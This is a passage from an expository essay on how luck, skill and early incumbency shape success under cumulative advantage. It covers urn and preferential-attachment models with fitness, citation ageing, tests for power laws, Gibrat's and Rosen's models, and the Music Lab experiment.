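As β approaches 1, the required head start grows without limit. This fits the result that no head start is enough under linear feedback, though a head start can still greatly delay the fitter side. If both stakes are large, r = 1.1 and the rival starts with twice as much, the fitter side draws level only after the rival has grown about 1,024-fold. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that if feedback instead grows exponentially with stake, and the stakes are large, the side that starts ahead wins even if the other side is fitter by a fixed multiple.

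Even when both sides start with many units, luck matters if the contest is close, but only within a narrow range. Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote a theorem for equally fit competitors under which, at β = 2, a side that starts with 10,041 units against 9,959 wins about 84% of the time, although its lead is less than 1%. Oliveira (2009) proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that, between equals, a side with more than half of a large total will very probably keep its lead, and its share will hardly fall.

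Market shares are therefore not enough to predict the winner, even if we know β and the fitness ratio. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, makes this point about urns in general. Early fluctuations can determine the outcome if the urn starts with a handful of balls, but the path is close to deterministic if it starts with many. A competitor with a small edge and a 50% share is thus in a very different position when the market totals 20 units than when it totals 2,000.

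The size of a unit therefore matters in applications. A unit in the model is one independent gain, so a company with a thousand customers who decide independently has a stake of about a thousand. A company with the same revenue from a single contract has a stake much closer to one, and its next success or failure could decide the contest. Customers who all follow the same reviewer also add less to a company's stake than the same number of independent customers would.

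### An edge in how well a competitor compounds

In the model so far, skill multiplies a feedback rule that both competitors share. But a better competitor might also be better at turning what it has into further growth, for example by reinvesting more of its profits. It would then have a higher β than its rival.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky report a theorem for this case, with both exponents above 1. Suppose one side has β = 1.5 and a million units, and the other has β = 2. By the same comparison of average finishing times, the second side needs just over 500 units to be the favourite. A slightly higher exponent can overcome a head start that a 10% higher multiplier could not realistically overcome. I would therefore be cautious about applying the large-stake rule to a real incumbent without evidence that its challengers grow in the same way.

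### Skill, luck and incumbency

When both sides follow the same feedback rule, sublinear feedback favours skill most, because the fitter side wins fairly soon and its starting stake eventually stops mattering. Linear feedback also favours skill, but only over a period that may be longer than the life of the market, career or technology. If the starting stakes are small, early luck can decide who leads for that entire lifetime.

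Under superlinear feedback, the starting stakes determine whether luck, ability or incumbency matters most. When both sides start small, luck decides most contests between competitors of similar ability. When both start large and nearly equal, the more capable side wins almost every time, and the feedback turns its slight superiority into a monopoly. When one side starts large and clearly ahead, the incumbent wins, and a modest head start is enough to cancel a 10% edge in ability. That head start may have come from luck at an earlier stage, when the stakes were small.

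## Whether a better late entrant overtakes the incumbent

In the two-sided contests, both competitors were present from the start. More often, the better competitor arrives late, when the incumbent already has a large stake, and other newcomers keep arriving after both. Bianconi and Barabási (2001) modelled this in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* by adding fitness to Barabási and Albert's growing network.

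Each new node gets a random, fixed fitness *f*. It attaches *m* links to existing nodes, choosing each node with probability proportional to its fitness times its number of links. Feedback is therefore linear (β = 1), but a young node with few links can still gain links quickly if it is fit enough.

### How fast a node grows

The combined pull of all nodes (the sum of fitness times links) grows in proportion to the number of steps. Call it CmT at step *T*. A node with *k* links then gains new ones at the rate

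dk/dT = fk/(CT)

so a node that entered at step *t* has, on average,

k = m(T/t)^(f/C)

The constant *C* depends on the fitness of the whole population. If each newcomer brings one link, averaging the formula over all entry dates shows that nodes of fitness *f* have received an average of f/(C − f) links. Since there is one link per node, the average of f/(C − f) over all nodes must be 1, which determines *C*.

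If all nodes are equally fit, *C* = 2*f* and a node's links grow as the square root of time, *T*, as in Barabási and Albert's model. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *C* is about 1.255. The fittest nodes' links then grow as *T*^0.80, and those of nodes half as fit grow as *T*^0.40. Bianconi and Barabási's simulations agreed closely with these exponents. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) gave the model its first rigorous analysis.

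### The overtaking time

Suppose an incumbent of fitness *f* entered at step *t*, and an entrant of higher fitness *f′* arrives at step *t′*. They have equal numbers of links, on average, when

(T/t)^(f/C) = (T/t′)^(f′/C)

*C* drops out, and the solution is

T = t′ × (t′/t)^(f/(f′ − f))

The exponent equals 1/(r − 1), where *r* is the fitness ratio, so it is 1 for a twofold edge, 2 for a 50% edge and 10 for a 10% edge. If the incumbent entered at step 100, the entrant overtakes it at about these steps:

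| Entrant's edge | Enters at step 110 | Enters at step 200 | Enters at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 121 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 133 | 800 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 285 | 204,800 | 10 trillion |

A 10% edge is therefore enough for an entrant to overtake the incumbent if it arrives almost immediately. If it arrives when the network is ten times larger, it takes the lead only after ten trillion members have joined, and few real fields will ever have that many.

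Each step is one arrival, and many fields grow exponentially, so the wait can be less extreme in years. If the number of nodes doubles every five years, the entrant at step 1,000 is about 17 years behind the incumbent. As long as the field keeps doubling at that rate, the entrant needs 1/(r − 1) times that delay to catch up, which is another 17 years with a twofold edge and 166 years with a 10% edge.

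This wait is long because the incumbent collected links while it had few rivals, whereas the entrant shares newcomers' links with many more nodes. Feedback is not the reason. If newcomers ignored existing links and chose by fitness alone (β = 0), each node's links would grow in proportion to f × ln(T/t). Setting this quantity equal for the incumbent and the entrant gives exactly the same average overtaking time, *T*.

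Feedback makes the incumbent's lead larger in the meantime. Suppose the entrant at step 1,000 is 10% fitter than every other node, including the incumbent. After a million steps, the incumbent averages 100 links and the entrant 45. Without feedback, they would average about 10.2 and 8.6.

Luck can also put the entrant ahead well before the average overtaking time. In the same example with feedback, the entrant leads after a million steps about 30% of the time. An entrant with no extra fitness would lead about 23% of the time, so most late entrants that lead at this point would have done so without it.

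### The three phases

Bianconi and Barabási noticed in *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* that the equation for *C* sometimes has no solution. *C* cannot be lower than the highest possible fitness, *h*, because the fittest nodes would then grow faster than the network. The average of f/(C − f) rises as *C* falls towards *h*. If the average is still below 1 when C = h, the formula doesn't account for all of the newcomers' links.

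Borgs and colleagues proved where these links go, and they distinguish three phases:

| Phase | When it occurs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | All nodes are equally fit | The oldest nodes have the most links on average |
| Fit-get-richer | Fitness varies, and the average of f/(h − f) is at least 1 | Fitter entrants overtake older nodes, but every node's share of all links tends to zero |
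| Innovation-pays-off | The average of f/(h − f) is below 1 | A constant fraction of links keeps moving to ever fitter newcomers |

The outcome depends on how common nodes near the maximum fitness are. These nodes contribute very large values to the average, so if there are many of them, the average exceeds 1. If fitness can take only a finite number of values, the innovation phase is impossible, because some nodes have exactly the maximum fitness and the average is infinite.

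Borgs and colleagues illustrate the condition with the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, *a* and *b*. A larger *b* makes values near 1 rarer. For *b* above 1, the average of f/(1 − f) is a/(b − 1), so the innovation phase occurs when *b* is greater than a + 1. The uniform distribution has a = b = 1 and belongs to the fit-get-richer phase. With a = 1 and b = 3, the average is ½, and only one node in a thousand has a fitness above 0.9, compared with one in ten under the uniform distribution. Half of all links then go to nodes with fitness increasingly close to 1 as the network grows.

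The beneficiaries must be newcomers. In this example, the fittest node at any moment and all nodes no fitter than it, including any that arrive later, will together receive at most half of the links in the long run. At least half must therefore go to fitter nodes that have not yet joined the network.

### Whether one winner can keep a fixed share

Bianconi and Barabási originally called the third phase "winner-takes-all" and concluded that the fittest node would keep a fixed fraction of all links however large the network grew. They gave Microsoft's dominance of operating systems as a possible example. Their simulations, with up to 100,000 nodes, appeared to support this conclusion.

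Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016), in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes*, proved that for a broad class of fitness distributions the largest node's share tends to zero, while a growing number of very fit nodes together hold a constant fraction. The leader's share apparently falls too slowly to notice in a network of 100,000 nodes.

Their results also indicate that the leader changes slowly. In the Beta example with a = 1 and b = 3, the current leader's position in the order of arrival grows roughly as the cube of the logarithm of the network's size. When the network grows from a million nodes to a trillion, that position typically increases only about eightfold. So even in the phase that most favours innovation, the leader is nearly always a very early entrant for a network of its size.

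One exceptional node can keep a fixed share of links if no newcomer ever matches its fitness. Suppose it is *r* times as fit as the other nodes, which are all equally fit. The growth equation implies that its share of all links tends to zero if *r* is 2 or less, and to (*r* − 2)/(*r* − 1) if *r* is greater than 2. At *r* = 3, that is half of all links. A node that is 10% or even 90% fitter than the others eventually leads such a network but does not dominate it.

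These results assume the odds of attachment follow the ratio of fitnesses, so a slightly fitter node is only slightly more attractive. In *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness* (2018), each newcomer instead compares several candidates and links to the fittest. Even a slightly fitter node then wins every direct comparison, and a single node can capture a lasting positive fraction of the links. How carefully newcomers compare candidates can therefore matter as much as how much the candidates differ in fitness.

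### When fitness adds instead of multiplying

Fitness may also help a node by a fixed amount, however popular the node is. Lodewijks and Ortgiese (2020), in *A Phase Transition for Preferential Attachment Models with Additive Fitness*, study a network in which a node's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to its number of incoming links plus its fitness. As a node gains links, its fitness makes up a smaller share of that sum.

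All nodes then grow with the same exponent, and fitness only sets a multiplier. If average fitness equals the number of links each newcomer brings, a node's incoming links grow approximately as f√(T/t), where f is its fitness, t is the network's size when it joined, and T is the network's current size. An entrant that arrives when the network is ten times larger than it was at the incumbent's entry must be more than √10, or about 3.2, times as fit to overtake it on average. A 10% edge is enough only if the network has grown by less than 21% when the entrant arrives. If the entrant arrives later, its expected number of links never catches up.

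Which node ends up largest depends on how common extreme fitness is. Lodewijks and Ortgiese prove that if the tail of the fitness distribution is thin enough, one of the old nodes has the most links regardless of fitness. For the average fitness assumed above, this holds roughly when the variance of fitness is finite. If the tail is heavier, the largest node combines early entry with very high fitness. If the tail is so heavy that average fitness is infinite, the largest node's number of links grows in proportion to the size of the whole network, and a typical node receives none.

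Citations may be closer to the additive case. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) describes a model in which authors find some papers by searching directly and others through the reference lists of papers they have already found. A paper's fitness affects its chance of being found by direct search, while papers that already have more citations are more likely to be found through reference lists. In such a field, a better paper gets a faster start but no permanent advantage in its rate of growth. Golosovsky also shows that additive fitness combined with superlinear feedback can produce runaway successes much like those of the multiplicative model, so the existence of such papers does not show which rule applies.

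### How often late entrants overtake in practice

If a node follows the growth formula, the logarithm of its links plotted against the logarithm of time is a straight line. The slope rises with fitness, so it offers a way to measure it. Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury (2009), in *Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web*, applied this method to 13 monthly snapshots of the web from June 2006 to June 2007. About 10 million pages lasted the whole year, and only 6.5% of them more than doubled their accumulated links. For most of the pages that did, the straight line fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.89.

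Kong and colleagues then looked at pages that began with fewer than 1,000 links and finished with more. They reasoned that if pages did not differ in fitness, the ones that crossed 1,000 would be those that started closest to it. But 48% of the pages that crossed had started below the cutoff this implies, and they displaced an equal number of pages that had started with more links. This is good evidence that a large early lead did not settle the outcome on the web, but weaker evidence that "talent" did, since a page helped by a lucky mention on a popular site would also count as talented. Incumbents also disappeared often, with at least 0.77 pages deleted for every page created.

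Early entry seems harder to overcome in citations. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of similar physics papers and finds that the earlier one tends to have more citations, which is hard to attribute to a difference in subject. Newman found an early-entry advantage close to the predicted size in 24 years of research on strange matter, a topic in particle physics.

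Newman also compared each network-theory paper with others published at about the same time. A 2006 paper with 63 citations was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for its contemporaries. The most cited paper in the field, an early one with 2,623 citations, was 7.1 standard deviations above the average for its own. The two papers stood out about equally among their contemporaries, although the later one had only about one fortieth of the citations.

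### What ageing changes

In Bianconi and Barabási's model, a node stays equally attractive forever. Papers go out of date, and this greatly helps late entrants. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined linear feedback and fitness with a loss of novelty that follows a bell curve in the logarithm of a paper's age. Their formula for a paper's citations so far is

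c = m(e^(λΦ) − 1)

where λ is the paper's fitness relative to the rest of the literature, Φ rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, and *m* is set to 30. Over its lifetime, a paper therefore collects m(e^λ − 1) citations. How quickly it peaks makes no difference to the total, and neither does its publication date.

Feedback still amplifies differences in fitness. A paper with fitness λ = 1 ends with about 52 citations, and one that is 10% fitter ends with 60, or 17% more. At λ = 3, the same 10% advantage raises the total from 573 to 783, or by 37%.

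Wang and colleagues give fitted values for a paper that took about four and a half years to collect most of its citations. If two papers age as that one did, and the second is 10% fitter but appears ten years later, then by their formula the second overtakes the first about 14 or 15 years after its own publication. Without ageing, the fitter paper could need longer to overtake the first than the field will exist.

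Papers and patents lose their attractiveness quickly as they age. In Golosovsky's review, the attractiveness of scientific papers falls roughly as the square of their age, and that of patents as their age to the power 1.3 to 1.6. In theory, ageing overcomes preferential attachment once this exponent exceeds 1. Golosovsky reports that, across networks in general, older nodes have more links, but the relationship is much weaker than the basic model predicts. The strong first-mover effects in Newman's data come from young, narrow fields, where the founding papers may not yet have had time to go out of date.

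Wang and colleagues tested their model on physics papers from the 1960s. They estimated each paper's fitness and ageing from its first five years and predicted its citations 25 years after that. The actual count fell within the predicted range for 93.5% of papers. Three rival growth models underestimated more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations. A version without feedback worked for papers with few citations but failed for more successful ones, which suggests that both fitness and feedback are needed. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) also reports that the model made good long-term predictions for two classes of papers.

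The success rate is impressive, but the predicted ranges widen when the early data are noisy. The model also cannot predict a revival, such as the surge of citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks four decades after publication. Golosovsky objects that the model has too many adjustable numbers, three for each paper, and that it assumes linear feedback (an exponent of 1), while large studies of citations found an exponent of about 1.25.

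### Fitness that looks like feedback

That measured exponent may be misleading. Golosovsky simulated 400,000 nodes that differed widely in fitness and gained links without feedback. Nodes with more links still gained new ones faster, almost exactly in proportion to the number they had, because they were mostly the fitter ones. Measuring feedback in these data without allowing for fitness would therefore have given a β close to 1.

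Estimating feedback and fitness together can give a very different answer. Ronda-Pupo and Pham (2018), in *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer*, did this for authors cited in the *Strategic Management Journal* between 1980 and 2017. The feedback exponent averaged only 0.29, and newer authors tended to be fitter at gaining citations than established ones. The figure comes from one journal and may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that some of the apparent advantage of being ahead comes from being better, or at least more attractive to cite.

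Another check is to compare nodes of the same age, since none has a head start. Under linear feedback, if equally fit nodes of one age average 100 links, fewer than one in 20,000 will reach 1,000. Kong and colleagues found that web pages of the same age follow a power law with an exponent of 2, in which such outliers are far more common. Either the pages differed in something besides age and ordinary luck, or feedback was superlinear, which would also widen the spread.

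### Does estimated fitness merely restate success?

If researchers infer fitness from growth, the claim that the fittest grew most can be true by definition. In Golosovsky's model without feedback, a node's fitness is the number of links it ends up with. In one test, Wang and colleagues selected papers with the same estimated fitness from three journals and found that their citation counts converged over 20 years. But the estimated fitness determines the predicted lifetime total, so if the estimates used the same 20 years of data, much of the convergence followed from how the papers were selected.

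The objection has less force against predictions of later citations from earlier ones. A description of the first five years would not help predict the next 25 unless papers differed in some lasting way. The slope method also partly separates fitness from early luck. Under linear feedback, early luck contributes a lasting factor that raises the line on the logarithmic graph without making it steeper. Kong and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that each page's fitness stayed constant, although a year is a short time to test it.

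It is much less certain whether the lasting difference is one of quality. Kong and colleagues judged the content of several of the fittest pages worthwhile, but they checked informally and already knew the scores. Ronda-Pupo and Pham point out that their fittest authors included many winners of the journal's prize for best paper, but that prize is partly based on citations, so it isn't an independent measure.

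Their rankings also give reason to doubt that fitness is a permanent trait of a person. They list the ten fittest authors in the citation network for each of four periods, and only one author appears on more than one list. An author's fitness here probably comes more from having a timely idea than from general ability.

Wang and colleagues avoid the question of intrinsic value by defining a paper's fitness as the research community's response to it, which can reflect its authors' fame. In Merton's example of Lewontin and Hubby, Lewontin's paper had roughly 525 citations and Hubby's had 310. If those were lifetime totals, Wang and colleagues' formula would give Lewontin's paper 20% higher fitness, even if some of the gap came from his reputation.

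## What heavy-tailed size distributions can and cannot show

Estimating fitness from growth requires a history of each competitor, but often the only data are sizes at a single date, such as counts of citations, customers or links. A few enormous members and an apparent power law are not enough to show that the rich got richer, though people often infer it. Many size distributions that look like power laws turn out not to be, and several different mechanisms can produce a genuine one.

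### How to test for a power law

For decades, researchers plotted sizes on logarithmic axes, and if the points fell near a straight line, they reported a power law with an exponent equal to the slope. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested this method on 10,000 artificial numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Straight lines fitted to the histograms gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution gave closer estimates, but a fitted line can't show whether data follow a power law.

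Their own method starts by fitting only the tail, since few real quantities follow a power law at all sizes. It estimates a minimum size x_min above which the power law holds, and then the exponent, which for continuous data is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

where the sum covers the *n* observations above the minimum. On the artificial numbers, this gave 2.50, with an uncertainty of 0.02. The uncertainty is roughly (α − 1)/√n, so with only 100 observations in the tail it would be 0.15.

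The next step is to test the fit by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measuring how far each one is from its own best fit. The *p*-value is the share that are further from their best fits than the real data are from theirs. If it is below 0.1, the method rejects the power law. A higher value means only that a power law is plausible, and a small sample can easily produce one even when the data don't follow a power law.

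The last step compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. A data set can pass the second step and still fit a lognormal better. When Clauset and colleagues examined 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws, they could rule out the power law for some but not all.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

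A network is scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the method to 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and other fields. A power law was plausible for 29% of them, and only 4% met the strictest criteria. The lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48% of cases and significantly worse in 12%. Networks of growing fungi made up 28% of the collection, and none of them plausibly followed a power law. Excluding them raises the share for which a power law is plausible from 29% to 40%, and the share meeting the strictest criteria from 4% to 5%.

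Barabási criticised Broido and Clauset's 2018 preprint for fitting a pure power law to every network. In real networks, nodes age, disappear and form links with other existing nodes, and theory predicts that these processes make the distribution deviate from a pure power law. He also pointed out that a power law with an exponential cutoff was favoured over the pure one in 51% of the preprint's networks. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the version with a cutoff includes the pure power law as a special case and so can never fit worse.

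His other objection was that the classification failed on networks with a known origin. Of the networks that Broido and Clauset had simulated with preferential attachment, only 62% reached even the weaker categories and none reached the strongest. The strongest category required nearly all of a network's distributions to pass, but a directed network has separate distributions for incoming links, outgoing links and their total. In citation networks, only incoming links should follow a power law. The published paper adds a check that requires only one distribution to pass. The simulated networks then reach the strongest category, but only 18% of the real ones do.

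Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, used a looser definition, which requires only that the tail approach a power law, with slowly varying deviations, as size goes to infinity. Among 115 networks, 49% of the undirected ones qualified, as did 24% of the directed ones if both incoming and outgoing links had to qualify and 82% if either was enough. The drawback is that no finite data set can show that a network fails to meet this definition, so they relied on three estimators agreeing that the exponent was below 5, a threshold they call arbitrary.

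Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, took random samples containing a quarter, half and three quarters of each network's nodes. If a network is scale-free, the distributions from these samples should fall on a single curve after rescaling. Of 185 networks, 27% passed a strict version of this test and another 23% passed a looser one. Very broad lognormal distributions, the main alternative, can also pass, so the test doesn't rule them out.

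Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free". One side uses it for a property of finite data, and the other for what a network would approach if it kept growing in the same way. The difference has little bearing on whether a network grew by cumulative advantage. Sublinear feedback doesn't produce a power law, and differences in fitness can change the tail, so a network that grew this way can still fail every test for a power law. Broido and Clauset themselves think preferential attachment has strong support in citation networks, but from evidence other than the shape of the distribution.

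### Other routes to a heavy tail

The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that firms grow by random percentages that don't depend on their size. Suppose 1,000 identical firms start at the same size, and chance raises or lowers each firm's size by about 20% a year. The logarithm of a firm's size is then a sum of independent shocks, so firm sizes approach a lognormal distribution. The standard deviation of the logarithm grows with the square root of time, from 0.2 after one year to 1 after 25 years and 2 after 100. The largest 1% of firms hold about 9% of the total after 25 years and 37% after 100.

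If firms grow on average, Gibrat's law is a form of cumulative advantage, because a larger firm has a larger expected gain in absolute terms. Later luck matters as much as early luck under Gibrat's law, unlike in the Pólya urn, where early luck becomes permanent, because a large firm is as likely as a small one to lose 20% in a bad year.

A small change to Gibrat's law produces a power law. Suppose firms can't fall below a minimum size, and the logarithm of size otherwise tends to drift downwards. The spread then stops growing, and sizes settle into a power law with exponent

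γ = 1 + 1/(1 − minimum size/average size)

If the minimum size is a tenth of the average, the power law's exponent is about 2.11. Simon's process has the same exponent at that ratio. So adding a lower bound on size is enough to turn a lognormal into a power law, even though luck and growth work the same way above the bound.

British wealth has a similar mixed shape. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) fits an exponential distribution to net wealth below about £100,000 and a power law above it, although the power-law fit uses five data points. A common explanation is that wages add to wealth while returns on assets multiply it. Even if this is correct, the curve can't show whether the richest investors were lucky or skilled.

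Rosen's superstar model needs neither luck nor feedback. It assumes that several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for one excellent performance, and that a performer can serve a large audience for little more effort than a small one, for example through recordings. In a simplified version, a performer of quality *q* earns an amount proportional to *q* from each listener, and reaching *n* listeners costs an amount proportional to nᵃ, where *a* is greater than 1. With the most profitable audience size, income is proportional to

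q^(a/(a − 1))

If *a* is 2, a performer who is 10% better earns 21% more. If *a* is 1.1, so that costs rise only slightly faster than the audience, the same performer earns 2.9 times as much.

Suppose that talent is lognormal and its logarithm has a standard deviation of only 0.1. With *a* = 1.1, incomes are also lognormal, and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1. Equal firms growing under Gibrat's law reach the same distribution after about 30 years, even though the largest firms in Gibrat's model are the luckiest and the highest earners in Rosen's are the most talented performers.

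Broad differences in fitness can also create a heavy tail without Rosen's magnification. Golosovsky estimated the fitness of papers published in 1984 in physics, economics and mathematics, and found a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in each field. Fitness here means eventual citations, so this result describes the inequality but doesn't explain why some papers are cited so much more than others.

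### A luck process and a skill process with the same sizes

Barabási recommends looking for preferential attachment in data that record when each link appeared. The usual test groups nodes by their current size and checks whether the larger ones gain more. But Golosovsky's simulated nodes passed it without any feedback. He shows that if fitness alone sets the rate of growth, the average gain of same-age nodes with *K* links is proportional to

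(K + 1) × N(K + 1)/N(K)

where N(K) is the number of nodes with *K* links. When fitness varies widely, N(K + 1) and N(K) are nearly equal for large *K*, so the average gain is proportional to K + 1. This is also the rule in Price's model.

The match is exact in a special case. Imagine 1,000 papers published on the same day. In the skill version, existing citations don't affect new ones. Each paper gains citations at a fixed average rate that depends on its quality, and these rates follow an exponential distribution across papers, with an average of one citation a year.

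In the luck version, all the papers are equally good. A paper with *K* citations after *t* years gains new ones at a rate of (K + 1)/(t + 1) a year. Existing citations therefore attract more, while the pull of each one weakens as newer papers compete for attention. In both versions, the probability that a paper has *K* citations after *t* years is

tᴷ/(1 + t)^(K + 1)

After nine years, the average is nine citations. About 100 papers have none, 42 have 30 or more, and ten have at least 44.

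The luck and skill versions also give the same forecasts. In both, a paper with 44 citations after nine years will receive another 4.5 in the tenth, on average. In the luck version, this is because existing citations attract more, and in the skill version, it is because the paper's record implies a high underlying rate. Every possible history has the same probability under both versions, so no statistical test of the citation records could tell them apart, even with the date of every citation. The urn and the biased coin were indistinguishable in the same way.

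In this example, citation counts among papers of the same age don't have a heavy tail. But if average citations rise with age as in Barabási and Albert's model, pooling papers of all ages gives the same power law in both versions.

The exact match depends on the exponential distribution of quality. Golosovsky reports that nodes of the same age in Wikipedia and citation networks, like those on the web, vary in size much more than linear feedback among equals predicts. He also notes that new nodes seem to have a small head start. In Barabási and Albert's model, a new paper initially attracts citations as if it already had as many as it has references, which is usually far more than one. Measurements for papers and patents mostly imply a head start of about one citation, and fitness-only growth produces a similar value. However, fitness alone doesn't explain why highly cited papers gain citations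 more than proportionally, which suggests that feedback also contributes.

### What tracking competitors can add

Luck and skill are easier to separate when they lead to different changes in rank. The firms under Gibrat's law and the performers in Rosen's model had the same sizes after 30 years. If talent is fixed, the performers' order never changes, but the correlation between the firms' log sizes at years 30 and 60 is only 0.71, so many leaders fall back. High turnover is evidence of continuing luck or changing ability. Low turnover is harder to interpret, because ranks stay the same both when talent is fixed and when early luck becomes permanent, as in the urn.

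Stable concentration doesn't show whether the same people stay at the top. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) cite their earlier finding that the top 10% of Polish scientists consistently produced about half of the country's publications over three decades. Those could have been the same scientists throughout, or new ones could have replaced them in each period.

Another test, proposed by Paul Allison and John Stewart in 1974, is whether inequality widens as a cohort ages. If scientists who have achieved more also gain more, those who started together should become more unequal over time. Allison and Stewart had to compare scientists of different ages at one date, but Allison and other colleagues followed true cohorts in a 1982 study. Kwiek and Roszka note that cumulative advantage does not account for differences among the youngest scientists, who have had little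 time to accumulate anything. The rival "sacred spark" hypothesis is that some scientists are exceptional from the beginning.

In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) applied the test to 26,876 holders of a competitive Brazilian research fellowship. They grouped researchers by years since their PhD and calculated each group's Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The index for publications rose almost in a straight line, by 0.019 per decade. The index for the number of different co-authors was higher but rose and fell with career age. The pattern for publications was clear in engineering, biology and health sciences, but weak in the humanities and applied social sciences.

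The rise over 30 years is less than 0.06, which is small compared with an overall Gini index of about 0.4, so most of the inequality was already present in the youngest groups. The sacred spark hypothesis would predict this, but luck in the first few years of a career could also have produced it. The groups also consist of different people who trained in different periods, and all had won a fellowship that rewards sustained output, so some of the trend may come from changes in science or in who was selected.

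Widening inequality isn't a reliable sign of luck. Gibrat's law produces it even among equals, but feedback that lets fitter competitors grow at a faster percentage rate also produces it. Cumulative advantage doesn't always widen inequality either. In the luck version of the citation example, the Gini index falls from 0.67 after one year to 0.53 after nine, because most papers by then have more than one citation. A rising index is good evidence against fixed differences in ability whose effects simply add up over time, since these would leave relative inequality stable or falling.

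Telling the two versions of the citation example apart would require an intervention, such as giving randomly chosen papers ten extra citations at the end of year nine. If feedback were at work, those papers would gain about one more citation in the following year than they otherwise would, whereas the extra citations would have no effect if only quality mattered.

### What the sizes are evidence for

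A heavy tail rules out the simplest form of luck, in which equal competitors gain independently and existing gains have no effect on later ones. If 1,000 equal papers averaged nine citations in this way, the chance of any reaching 30 would be about one in 36,000. In both versions of the example, about 42 papers reach 30. Inequality on this scale is strong evidence that the competitors differ, that gains compound, or that rewards magnify small differences, but it doesn't show which.

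The distribution also shows how large a lead to expect. When sizes are independent draws from a power law with exponent γ, the largest is at least *x* times the second largest with probability x^(1 − γ). Wagner calculates that the "80–20 rule", under which the richest fifth hold four fifths of the wealth, corresponds to an exponent of about 2.16. At that exponent, the leader is at least twice as large as the runner-up about 45% of the time, and at least ten times as large about 7% of the time. A twofold lead is therefore unremarkable among leaders in such fields.

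## Experiments that rerun the same market in parallel

Sales figures from a single run of a market can't show whether the winner was better or luckier, but reruns can. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) use the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected before it sold millions of copies. Some might call this luck, while a fan might say the publishers failed to see that the book had what readers wanted. If history could be rerun several times from the day of publication, a book that succeeded because of its own qualities would be a bestseller every time.

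Nobody can do this with a real book, but researchers can do it with a small market that they build themselves.

### The Music Lab design

Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Their 2006 study had 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans who came from a website for teenagers. It consisted of two consecutive experiments, with just over 7,000 people in each.

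In each experiment, the site randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight influence worlds of about 700 people each. People in these worlds also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the eight influence worlds were separate runs of the same market.

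Experiment 2 made popularity more prominent than experiment 1 did. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In experiment 2, people in the influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

The design works only if the songs are new to the participants. Salganik, Dodds and Watts excluded bands that toured widely or had popular web pages (*Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability*, 2006). A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining bands. The researchers also asked participants whether they had heard of three similar bands that were not in the experiment and one that did not exist. About 14% said they had heard of the invented band, roughly the same share as for two of the three real ones.

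### Inequality and unpredictability

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its fraction of all downloads in its world. For inequality they used the Gini index:

G = average difference in share between two songs / (2 × average share)

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. A Gini index of 0.5 therefore means that two randomly chosen songs differ by about 2.1 percentage points on average, and an index of 0.19 means that they differ by about 0.8 points. Salganik and Watts give these values:

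| | Experiment 1 (random grid) | Experiment 2 (ranked list) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini index, influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a middling song | about 7% | about 5% |

All 16 influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world in the same experiment, and every influence world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1.

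A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its market share between two influence worlds, taken over all 28 pairs. The market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs. There was only one independent world, so the researchers split its participants at random into two halves of about 700, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

This comparison is necessary because small groups differ even when nobody influences anyone. In experiment 1, each half had about 790 downloads, or 16 per song. By a rough calculation, sampling alone would make a typical song's share differ by 0.6 percentage points between those halves. In both experiments, the influence worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, but the evidence for this increase is weaker (p ≈ 0.06).

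### Success was not simply random

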